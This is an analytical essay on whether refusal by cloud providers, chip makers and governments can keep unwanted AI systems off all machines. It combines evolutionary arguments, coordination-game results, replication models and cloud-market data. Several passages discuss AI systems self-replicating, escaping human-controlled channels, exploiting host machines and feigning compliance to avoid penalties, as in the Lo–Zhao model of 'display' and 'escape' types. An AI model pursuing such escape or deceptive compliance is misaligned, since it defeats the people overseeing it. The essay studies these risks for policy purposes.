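# The weakest-link problem in refusing to host AI: many compute providers, many jurisdictions

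## Why refusing to host AI is proposed as a check, and why one exception may undo it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, so it does nothing until a computer runs it. If enough people object to a particular system, the owners of computers can refuse to run it, even without understanding how it works. The usual objection is that the world has very many computers for hire, under many governments, so a system that ninety-nine owners refuse can still run on the hundredth owner's machine.

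A *gatekeeper* is a company or public authority whose consent a computing job needs to run or keep running. An *unwanted workload* is a computing job, here usually a running AI system, that some gatekeepers want to keep off all machines. The term covers a fraud operation but also a harmless chatbot that a government dislikes, so the gatekeepers may be wrong to object. A *willing host* is a provider that accepts a workload others refuse, either knowingly or because its checks are weak. *Displacement* is the movement of a refused activity to another provider or country. A *weakest-link problem* arises when the least strict participant sets the result for everybody.

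### What a running AI system needs

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. At one byte per number, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. A developer can decide who uses the model while the file stays private. Publishing the file permanently ends that control because nobody can recall the copies, and theft has much the same effect.

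Chips are harder to get. To answer at a useful speed, a large model must be loaded into the fast memory of specialised AI chips, and a terabyte of weights fills at least thirteen 80-gigabyte chips, or two servers. Training such a model takes thousands of chips, but running one copy does not, and small models can run on a laptop. The owner of the servers, often a cloud company that rents them out by the hour, can refuse a customer. Further up the supply chain, chip makers and the governments that license chip exports can also restrict access.

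A power company can also disconnect a data centre that draws a hundred megawatts, but it would have trouble picking out a single eight-chip server, which draws about ten kilowatts, roughly the average use of eight American homes. People outside the building can use the system only through a network connection, which carriers can refuse to provide. Someone also has to pay, and banks and card companies can refuse to process the payments. Courts and regulators can order any of these firms to stop providing their services.

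A running system needs weights, chips, power, a network and a payer at the same time. Withholding any one of these can therefore stop it, but only if every available supplier of that one thing refuses. Suppose three hundred firms rent out suitable chips and all but one turn a customer away. The customer can still use the remaining firm, after some delay and perhaps at a higher price. But if all three hundred depend on a single firm for a part they cannot replace, that firm can stop the workload alone, as long as it can tell which host is running it.

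### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

One debate over who decides which AI systems run grew out of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Hendrycks uses evolutionary theory to argue that competition between companies and between militaries will probably leave the most influential AI systems selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend anything. The argument uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever does well.

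Behind the conditions is the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is how much of the trait variant $i$ has, $w_i$ is how many copies that variant leaves, and bars mark averages. The covariance is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term covers changes that occur during copying. The equation doesn't specify who or what determines $w_i$. For AI, the people who own computers partly determine it, because a variant that nobody runs anywhere leaves no running copies.

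Hendrycks's argument that competition favors selfish AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) rests on the rules companies give them. For example, one firm may tell its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible firm tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other firms will imitate it. An appendix considers the objection that humans do the choosing. Hendrycks answers that competition pushes people to choose whatever keeps them competitive, and that even if some select against selfish traits, others may still build systems that have them. This is a weakest-link argument about developers rather than hosts.

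In the 2024 preprint *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. On the usual biological criterion, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI meets that criterion, since GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Commercial competition need not erode safety either. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for crashes.

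Boudry and Friederich caution that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army that selects AI systems for lethality has domesticated them in the relevant sense. Their reassurance also depends on humans always keeping control of the copying. Systems that copied themselves unsupervised, as computer viruses do, would have "gone feral", and the two philosophers share Hendrycks's alarm about that case. They do not rule out that a rogue actor sets up such a contest, or that someone lets a system loose by mistake.

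Hosting matters to that condition because an AI system reproduces, in the sense relevant here, when another copy starts to run, and that copy needs a machine. Domestication therefore lasts only as long as every machine owner continues to decide what runs on their machines.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels challenged this reassurance in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and humans gradually lose control. They doubt the comparison with farm animals because developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might well help it escape, while farmers selected for traits such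 as milk yield, which do not help a cow escape.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers two further objections that bear directly on refusal. The three wrote that the domestication argument "largely presumes centralized control over replication and variation". When developers publish weights, copying and modification are easy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. The three also warned that attempted control "(unless 100% efficient) will select for the capability to circumvent the control", much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

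Some invented numbers illustrate that second mechanism. Suppose 1,000 copies of an unwanted system are running, and ten of them have a feature that hides them from hosts' checks. A sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones. That leaves about ten of each, so the hidden copies have gone from 1% of the population to half of it. A sweep that removed only half of the ordinary copies would have left the hidden ones at 2%. The thorough sweep selects much more strongly for evasion, but it also cuts the total from 1,000 to about 20. If the survivors can multiply and pass the feature on, the next sweep will work less well. If they can't, the hosts have simply removed 98% of the copies. The antibiotic comparison therefore applies only to systems that reproduce or that people keep copying.

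The three scientists recommend a correspondingly strict remedy. Human control over AI reproduction has to be centralised, "absolute and complete", according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Independent companies under separate governments do not come close to providing such control.

Boudry replies that many human choosers with different tastes are still breeders. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without a central programme, often without much thought. Diversity of taste should even make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type. Where users select for offensive capability, the harm comes from human bad actors obtaining the traits they selected for.

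This is a persuasive account of where selfish drives come from, but it also suggests that refusing to host AI may not work as a check. Among thousands of independent breeders, some did breed fighting dogs even though others disapproved. Someone who wants a system that everyone else refuses to host, and has the servers to run it, is both a breeder in Boudry's sense and a willing host.

Boudry also thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or malice, and that they would be very hard to stamp out. Boudry compares them to computer viruses, which defenders have held in check for decades without eliminating them. On this view, containment can be good enough even if some systems escape it.

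The argument continued in the letters pages of PNAS in July 2026, where Boudry wrote that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appealed to the precautionary principle, arguing that uncertainty is no reason to wait when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They added that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They did not return to the point about many breeders.

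In April, according to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues' paper held that known agents could not fully self-replicate and that humans still provided the upkeep. By July they could cite new evidence from experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and from others in which the systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in host machines. A system that copies itself by breaking in doesn't need a willing host, so that route is a problem more for computer security than for refusal.

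Eight days later, in a second letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) called for rules that an auditor could check. They want regulators to ask whether a system can "become a lineage", meaning a population of copies that persist, change and undergo selection. They would make release conditional on thresholds such as "no autonomous cloud acquisition", which would bar a system from obtaining servers for itself. These duties fall on developers, but a developer or host outside the regulator's reach could ignore them.

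In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry rejects the precautionary principle because it ignores the benefits people forgo when they block a technology, such as nuclear power. The same essay endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which the three scientists also want. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how urgent the matter is. The ban would have to hold even in countries that never adopted it.

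### The weakest-link objection

The objection to refusal as a check does not depend on any of this biology. Stated in full, it runs:

1. Apart from break-ins, an AI system runs only on machines whose owners consent to run it.
2. A workload that one host refuses can move to another (displacement).
3. *One willing host suffices* to keep an unwanted workload running.
4. *Some host will always be willing*, because hosts are many and work under different incentives and laws.
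5. Therefore refusal will not keep an unwanted workload off all machines, however many hosts take part.

Evolution can make the problem worse over time if the surviving copies multiply. But the conclusion holds even for a program that never changes and that a human customer moves from one cloud company to the next.

The two premises in italics are the ones to test, and they can be tested against past cases, including the bitcoin miners China banned in 2021 and the hosting firms that served spammers.

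Whether one willing host is enough to defeat a refusal depends on which harm the refusal is meant to prevent. Two servers can keep one copy of a very large model running, but they cannot serve millions of users. If the fear is that a single copy will help someone build a weapon, or will spread by itself, one small host may be enough. If the fear is mass fraud, or AI doing a large share of an economy's work without supervision, the amount of computing matters, and refusal by the largest providers could achieve a lot even if the workload survives somewhere (Lo and Zhao have a formal model of how many refusals are enough). The willing host's own suppliers can also refuse to serve it.

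Hendrycks's point about competitive pressure supports the claim that some host will always be willing. Each refusal leaves the customer with fewer options, so the remaining hosts can charge more and have a stronger incentive to accept. Boudry and Friederich's airline example suggests the opposite, since competition among airlines rewarded caution. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because an airline depends on many passengers who are afraid of crashing, while a host can survive on one customer who wants the workload to run. The harm falls on strangers, perhaps in another country, so the host would need something else to fear, such as a court, a regulator, or a bank that threatens to close its account.

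## How many refusals are enough: the arithmetic

Suppose a customer takes an unwanted workload to $n$ hosts, each host refuses with probability $r$, and the hosts decide independently. The workload stays off every machine only if all of them refuse, and the chance of that is

$$P = r^n$$

If each host refuses with probability $r = 0.99$, five hosts keep the workload out about 95% of the time, but two hundred do so only about 13% of the time. For two hundred hosts to reach 95%, each would have to refuse with probability of about 0.9997, accepting roughly one request in 3,900. The best evidence of how reliably real gatekeepers refuse comes from tests in which researchers asked them to break their own rules.

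The average refusal rate can be misleading. If each of two hundred hosts refuses 99.5% of requests, they will all refuse a workload 37% of the time. If 199 always refuse and one always accepts, the average is still 99.5%, but the workload is always hosted.

It also matters why a host accepts. A host with a firm policy of refusing will refuse however often the customer asks, but a host that sometimes accepts by mistake, because a clerk or a filter missed something, may refuse one attempt and accept the next. The customer can then try again under another name, so $n$ is the number of attempts rather than the number of hosts. Five hosts that each face forty independent attempts do no better than two hundred hosts that face one each.

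### Shared suppliers and shared laws

Real hosts don't decide independently, and this usually helps the side that wants to refuse. One way to express the benefit is an *effective n*, the number of independent hosts that would give the same chance of unanimous refusal:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln P}{\ln r}$$

If the same two hundred hosts are spread over ten countries, and each country's law determines whether its hosts accept the workload, only ten decisions matter. If each country forbids the workload with probability 0.99, the chance that all ten forbid it is about 90%.

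A shared supplier can help just as much. Suppose the hosts still decide independently but all depend on one network carrier that detects the workload and cuts it off nine times in ten. The workload runs only if some host accepts it and the carrier misses it, which happens with probability $(1 - 0.99^{200}) \times 0.1$, or about 9%. The carrier raises the chance of keeping the workload out from 13% to 91% and lowers the effective $n$ from two hundred to nine.

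Hosts may also agree because they see the same request. Suppose half of all unwanted workloads are so blatant that every host refuses them, while each host refuses the subtler half 98% of the time. Each host still refuses 99% of unwanted workloads overall, but together the hosts now keep out 51% of them, the same share as 67 independent hosts that each refuse 99%.

Hosts share only a few suppliers of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. But a chip maker's refusal to sell to a willing host works slowly, because it does little about the chips the host already has.

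When hosts decide together, one wrong decision affects all of them. In the ten-country example, one permissive law makes an average of twenty hosts available to the AI, while an independent mistake makes only one available.

### Why well-meaning hosts still leak

None of this explains why $r$ is less than one. Greed is an obvious reason, but others apply even when every host wants no one to run the workload.

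A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available is the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest. Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link, retold in *Efficient coordination in weakest-link games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011), is a flat island where each citizen builds a dike along one stretch of coast. If the sea gets over the lowest dike, it floods everybody.

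The most accommodating host determines whether a workload runs, so keeping it off all machines is a weakest-link problem, while finding a host is a best-shot problem for the customer.

Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with ordinary public goods, people undersupply weakest-link goods less and best-shot goods more. An islander who skimps on a dike can't rely on the neighbours' dikes, because one low dike floods the whole island. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found the predicted pattern. But the reasoning requires every participant to want the good, so it doesn't apply to a host that earns money from the workload and expects the harm to fall on strangers.

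Even people who all want the same outcome may fail to reach it, as van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) showed in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Students at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16. In each round every player privately chose an effort $e_i$ from 1 to 7, and earned, in dollars,

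$$u_i = 0.20 \times \min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - 0.10 \times e_i + 0.60$$

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. The players could not talk, and after each round they normally learned only the group's minimum.

Nobody in this game gains by choosing a lower effort than the others, and everyone is best off if all choose 7, the highest effort. But first-round choices were widely scattered, and within ten rounds 72% of players had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free for some groups. In those groups, 84% of players chose 7 immediately, and 96% did so by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% went down to the lowest effort within five rounds, even though they had just seen the good outcome. Players who kept the same partner did much better, with 90% reaching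 the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters reshuffled pairs every round, effort showed no clear trend.

The $r^n$ formula largely explains the difference between pairs and groups. Suppose a player thinks that each other person will choose 7 with probability 0.95 and will otherwise choose 1. Choosing 7 pays better than the safe $0.70 from choosing 1 only if the chance that *all* the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, that chance is 95%. With fourteen others, it is $0.95^{14}$, or 49%, so the sensible choice is 1. Crawford calls the underlying problem strategic uncertainty, meaning that players understand the game but can't be sure what the others will do.

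If effort stands for how strictly a host checks its customers, the experiment suggests that a large group of hosts could end up with lax checks even if all of them preferred strict ones, because each would be reluctant to pay for checks that one careless competitor makes useless. The free-effort rounds suggest a remedy, which is to make the checks so cheap that a host loses little if its competitors skip them.

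Researchers still dispute how general the collapse is. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed the later experiments in *When and Why?*. Several teams replicated the collapse, with groups as small as six, but others found they could prevent it by letting players state their intentions beforehand, raising the reward for success, or starting with a small group and adding members slowly. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it, because real people usually can talk to each other and do meet again.

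In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) let players choose whom they interacted with. Players excluded those who made little effort, the excluded players then made more, and the groups reached full coordination. Welfare was about 50% higher than in games without that choice. The 2011 draft reports the same pattern in groups of 24. The equivalent among hosts would be for carriers and cloud companies to cut off a lax host until it tightens its checks.

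These remedies work on people who want to cooperate but doubt that others will. They are much less promising against a host that wants the customer's money, because a host can profit from being the only one willing, while nobody in the experiment profits from being the weakest link.

Honest disagreement is enough to cause a leak as well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine $N$ people who each have the power to take some action that affects everybody. All of them care only about the common good, but each estimates the action's value with some random error. If the true value is $V^*$ and the errors have cumulative distribution $F$, then one person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good with probability $p = 1 - F(-V^*)$. The chance that at least one of them does so is

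$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

This is the earlier formula with $r = 1 - p$. When the action's harm equals one standard deviation of the error in judgement, each person gets it wrong about 16% of the time, so with four people the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The harm has to be about three and a half standard deviations for two hundred hosts with equally noisy judgement to refuse unanimously 95% of the time. So well-meaning hosts can probably all refuse a workload that is obviously and extremely harmful, but at least one will accept a moderately harmful one.

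Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position are less willing to act alone. In one version, each person acts only if their estimate of the action's value exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of people who could act. By this principle, a provider that learns fifty others have turned a customer away should question its own favourable judgement.

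Bostrom and colleagues call the opposite of the curse spoiling. When an initiative needs everyone's consent, one mistaken objection stops it, as a veto does in the United Nations Security Council. A carrier that all hosts depend on has that power, so this dependence reduces the effective $n$ but also makes it easier to block a harmless workload by mistake. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. A host that defies all the others is useful when a government wants to suppress a harmless chatbot.

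### What a leak lets through

All of these calculations count a single acceptance as complete failure. That is right for some harms, but for others it matters how much hosting remains available.

The supply of chips sets one limit on the unwanted workload. If willing hosts hold 1% of the world's AI chips, the workload can't use more than that 1%. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, were in operation at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million sold. One percent of these totals is equivalent to 160,000 to 200,000 H100s. At sixteen chips per copy, 160,000 chips can run 10,000 copies of a trillion-weight model. OpenAI set about that many agents to work on a single mathematical problem in September 2026 (Crawley and Tanaka, *Ecology of AI Agents*, 2026). The limit rules out running a large part of the economy on the willing hosts' machines,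 but it would still allow a good deal of fraud or hacking.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all five refused a workload, the remaining 29% would be more than 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which exceeds Epoch's best guess for the combined computing power of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Most of those chips are busy with other work, so the customer would have to outbid their current users, but computing would not be scarce for a well-funded customer.

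A second limit applies to systems that spread by placing new copies with hosts, whether they do this themselves or people do it for them. Suppose each copy runs for one period and makes ten attempts to place a new copy in that time. If hosts accept 15% of attempts, each copy produces 1.5 new copies on average, and a thousand copies become about 58,000 after ten periods. If hosts accept 5%, each copy produces 0.5 on average, and about one copy is left after ten periods. The dividing line is an acceptance rate of 10%, so refusing somewhat more than nine attempts in ten is enough to make the population die out. That is well short of the 100% efficiency that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had in mind.

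Chance also matters while there are few copies. Even at a 15% acceptance rate, a line that starts from a single copy has about a 37% chance of dying out, because the first few copies may all be unlucky.

Crawley and Tanaka give a more general version. They write about agents that break into computers or steal credentials, but the equation works equally well for renting:

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

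Here $N$ is the number of running copies, $\tau$ the length of an attempt, $q$ the probability that it succeeds, $\kappa$ the number of copies added per success, and $\mu$ the fraction of copies lost during an attempt. The population grows if $q$ exceeds $\mu/\kappa$. In the example above, every copy stops after one period, so $\mu = 1$, and ten attempts per copy have the same effect as $\kappa = 10$, so the threshold is 10%. The threshold falls if copies last longer. If only a fifth of the copies disappear in each period, a 2% acceptance rate keeps the population steady, and a 5% rate, which caused rapid decline in the example, produces growth of 30% per period.

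Crawley and Tanaka also model cooperation between copies, letting the success probability rise with population size as copies divide the work and share what they find. This produces a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. In their example, sixteen copies succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate to maintain their numbers. If each doubling of the population reduces the failure rate by only about 2.4%, the critical size is about 463 copies. They chose these values to illustrate the effect and did not measure them. If something like this effect holds, a tight cap on capacity would limit the damage and might also keep the population too small to grow.

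The reassuring result at 5% acceptance has a serious weakness because it assumes that every host accepts one request in twenty at random. It is at least as plausible that one host in twenty accepts every request and the rest accept none. In that case, a copy that tries ten hosts has a 40% chance of finding a willing one. That copy, and any others that learn the address, can then keep returning to the same host, so their success rate jumps from 5% to nearly 100% and the population grows until that host is full.

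From then on the refusals elsewhere have no effect on whether copies find a place. What matters is how much room the willing hosts have and how quickly somebody removes the copies. If the willing hosts have room for $K$ copies, a copy runs for an average time $U$ before someone shuts it down, and it takes a time $D$ to start a replacement, then the average number running is

$$K \times \frac{U}{U + D}$$

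With room for 10,000 copies and one day to start a replacement, an average of nearly 9,700 copies are running if copies are removed after thirty days, compared with 400 if they are removed after an hour. The willing host won't remove them, so the job falls to its suppliers or to a government that can reach it. Refusal by other hosts helps by keeping $K$ small, but it can't replace someone who can act against the willing host.

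### When harsher refusal backfires

The arithmetic so far assumes that the unwanted systems do not change in response to refusal. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), the economist Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, both at the MIT Sloan School of Management, present a model in which the mix of systems does change. They suppose that people judge AI systems and hold back the replication of those they judge to be *self-directed*, meaning that the systems put all their resources into replicating themselves. Refusing to host a system is one way to hold it back, because it denies the system computing power.

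The model has four types of system, and copies inherit their type. Each type has a growth factor, which is the number of copies in the next generation for every copy in this one. Without penalties or extra burdens, the growth factor is $m$. People misjudge a system with probability $\epsilon$, and a system they judge self-directed loses a fraction $\pi$ of its offspring.

- The *self-directed* type makes no concessions, and people usually catch it: $g_S = m[1 - (1-\epsilon)\pi]$.
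- The *compliant* type spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on serving humans, and people sometimes penalise it by mistake: $g_C = m(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi)$.
- The *display* type pays $c_D$ to look compliant while remaining self-directed, and avoids the penalty: $g_D = m(1-c_D)$.
- The *escape* type pays $c_E$ to replicate outside the channels that humans control, and also avoids the penalty: $g_E = m(1-c_E)$.

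The type with the highest growth factor eventually takes over. Compliance beats self-direction only if the penalty is large enough to outweigh the cost of serving humans. Setting $g_C > g_S$ and solving for $\pi$ gives the lower limit in Lo and Zhao's Proposition 7:

$$\pi > \pi_L = \frac{c}{1 - 2\epsilon + c\epsilon}$$

There is an upper limit too, because harsh penalties also hit compliant systems that people misjudge, while display and escape avoid them. Compliance beats both of those only if

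$$\pi < \pi_U = \frac{\min(c_D, c_E) - c}{\epsilon(1-c)}$$

In Lo and Zhao's example, serving humans takes 10% of a compliant system's resources ($c$), display takes 15% ($c_D$), escape takes 20% ($c_E$), and people misjudge one system in ten ($\epsilon$). Compliance wins between a lower limit of $0.10/0.81$, or 0.123, and an upper limit of $0.05/0.09$, or 0.556. Display sets the upper limit. Escape takes too many resources to win at any penalty, since it would need $\pi$ above 1.11 and a system can't lose more than all its offspring.

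A willing host makes escape easier. Suppose it cuts $c_E$ from 0.20 to 0.11 and nothing else changes. The upper limit falls to $0.01/0.09 = 0.111$, below the lower limit of 0.123, so no penalty makes compliance win. The table gives the growth factors divided by $m$ for the three penalties Lo and Zhao use, with a column for the lower $c_E$.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape at cost 0.20 | Escape at cost 0.11 | Winner, costly escape | Winner, cheap escape |
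|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.890 | Self-directed | Self-directed |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.890 | Compliant | Escape |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.890 | Display | Escape |

When escape is easy, harsher penalties don't help, but more accurate judgments do. If people halve their error rate to 5%, the limits become 0.110 and 0.222, and there is again a range of penalties in which compliance is the better choice, because fewer compliant systems are penalized by mistake. This is an argument for hosts to use better checks rather than blanket suspicion, since a host that turns away many harmless customers gives them a reason to move to the willing host too.

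The conclusion depends on some strong assumptions. For this part of the model, Lo and Zhao leave out sudden failures that hit many systems at once and any rewards humans might give to helpful systems. They assume that display and escape always succeed once a system has spent the resources they require. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, and say that parameters such as the accuracy of human judgement are hard to estimate.

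For hosting, the model's most important omission is capacity. The escape type's growth factor stays at $0.89m$ however many copies have already escaped, as though willing hosts never filled up. If those hosts hold 1% of the world's chips, escaped systems can win in the model and still be limited to that 1%. Escape would also get harder as copies competed for the remaining places, which could bring back the range in which compliance wins.

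The takeover may also be slow. At a penalty of 0.3, the escape type grows about 2% faster per generation than the compliant type, so it would take around 240 generations to grow from 1% of the two types' combined population to half. Lo and Zhao define a generation as a cycle of training and deployment, which they estimate takes three months to a year. At that pace, the change would take at least sixty years. If copies instead move between hosts every day and keep whatever helped them to escape, 240 generations would take about eight months.

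## Who could refuse today: providers, countries and their incentives

The largest potential gatekeepers are the *hyperscalers*, a handful of very large cloud companies. Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon took 26% of that, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI) had 3%, and CoreWeave, Anthropic and Salesforce had 2% each. Twelve more companies had around 1% each. Together, these 21 companies had roughly 90% of the market, and all other providers shared the remaining $17 billion or so.

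The big three's combined share is now 61%. It was 63% a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). These figures measure revenue from all cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to who controls AI chips.

### Smaller hosts and private machines

*Neoclouds* are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a rating of AI clouds by the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number of providers at 323, up from 209 in November 2025 and 124 in October 2024. It reviews 77 of them and gives medals to 19.

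A medal in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) is little evidence of whether the provider would refuse anyone. None of the ten categories of criteria, which range from security to pricing, covers how carefully a provider vets its customers. Easy sign-up earns credit, so a provider that wants a better rating has some reason to ask customers fewer questions.

The 323 are not all independent either. SemiAnalysis's first survey also included brokers and aggregators, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*, and these may be reselling other companies' machines. If the owner of those machines refuses a workload, several resellers can no longer host it. Some neoclouds also have a single point of failure in their network, since the research firm Omdia found that one in five buys its internet connection from only one carrier (BizTechReports,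 2026).

Peer-to-peer marketplaces, such as Golem and Akash, let people rent their machines to strangers. In *RATIO1*, a white paper for a competing network, Damian, Bleotiu and colleagues (2025) point out that Amazon suspends accounts that host illegal content or launch attacks, but they found it unclear what the decentralised projects do. Their own network verifies the identity of people who supply machines and can expel them, but keeping out an unwanted workload requires checks on the people who submit jobs. Home machines on such networks suit small models, but home internet connections are too slow for the constant data exchange between chips that share a trillion-weight model.

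Many hosts rent space, power and cooling in somebody else's building, which is called co-location. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis tracks more than 6,000 data-centre sites. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of the world's co-location capacity in June 2025 and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. A landlord can evict a host, but it usually sees only how much power the host draws, so it would need a complaint or a court order to learn of a problem. Eviction would also cut off all the host's other customers.

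Finally, anyone who owns suitable chips can host AI themselves. Companies ran 36% of their computing workloads on their own premises in 2025, the same share as in the cloud, according to an Omdia estimate in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. Those who host their own AI don't need a cloud company, so only a government or one of their suppliers can stop them.

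### Counting the countries

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map AI clouds by country. In October 2023 the researchers used company websites and customer interfaces to list every cloud region of six hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres near a particular city, and customers choose which region runs their job. For each region, the researchers recorded whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia AI chips. They also interviewed ten experts.

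They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from China. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered the chips. China had 27 such regions and the United States had 22, which together was nearly as many as the other 28 countries combined. Only nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip, and eight of those were in the United States.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training AI models the "Compute North" and countries whose chips are better suited to running them the "Compute South". Countries with no public AI cloud are "Compute Deserts". In their data, 17 countries had the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, while 13 had only the V100, a chip from 2017. The distinction between North and South matters less for hosting than for training. A trillion-weight model could still run on V100s, but more slowly, and it would need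 at least thirty-two 32-gigabyte chips instead of thirteen 80-gigabyte ones.

The census shows which chips each region offers but not how many. It also leaves out Google's own AI chips and all the smaller providers. The interviewees thought some regions had very few chips, but none would or could give numbers.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú, 2025) repeats the exercise with nine providers that hold about 70% of the market. This time it distinguishes three kinds of national control: a country can have AI data centres on its territory, be home to the companies that own them, or be home to the companies that supply the chips.

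ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 132 AI regions in 33 countries, counted by territory. Twenty-four of those countries had chips for training models, and the other nine could only run them. Brazil was the only host in South America. The first census, which counted 30 countries, had also found older chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so the rise to 33 was not simply a matter of adding new countries.

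The number is much smaller when counted by ownership. American and Chinese companies manage 90% of AI computing, according to Deloitte's summary of the study. The same companies recur from country to country. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon and Microsoft cloud regions, open or announced, in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and India. Chip vendors are just as concentrated. Four of the five main ones that Epoch AI names are American, and the fifth, Huawei, is Chinese.

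The table applies the earlier formula $r^n$ to these counts, supposing that each gatekeeper decides independently and refuses 99% of the time.

| Gatekeepers | Number | What they cover | Chance that all refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers tracked by SemiAnalysis | 323 | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and resellers | 4% |
| Cloud companies with about 1% of revenue or more | 21 | Roughly 90% of cloud revenue | 81% |
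| Countries with AI cloud regions | 33 | The AI regions of nine large providers | 72% |
| Home countries of the main providers | 2 | 90% of AI computing | 98% |

The last row looks reassuring partly because it leaves out a tenth of the world's AI computing. It also depends on the assumption that Washington and Beijing can control what their companies do abroad. International law recognises a claim to such control under the *nationality principle*, which allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, in addition to its jurisdiction over what happens on its territory.

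*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how far that claim could reach, using public information on who operates 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, with 5% of the investment, which is probably an underestimate because public information on China is scarce. The researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects, worth 36% of the investment.

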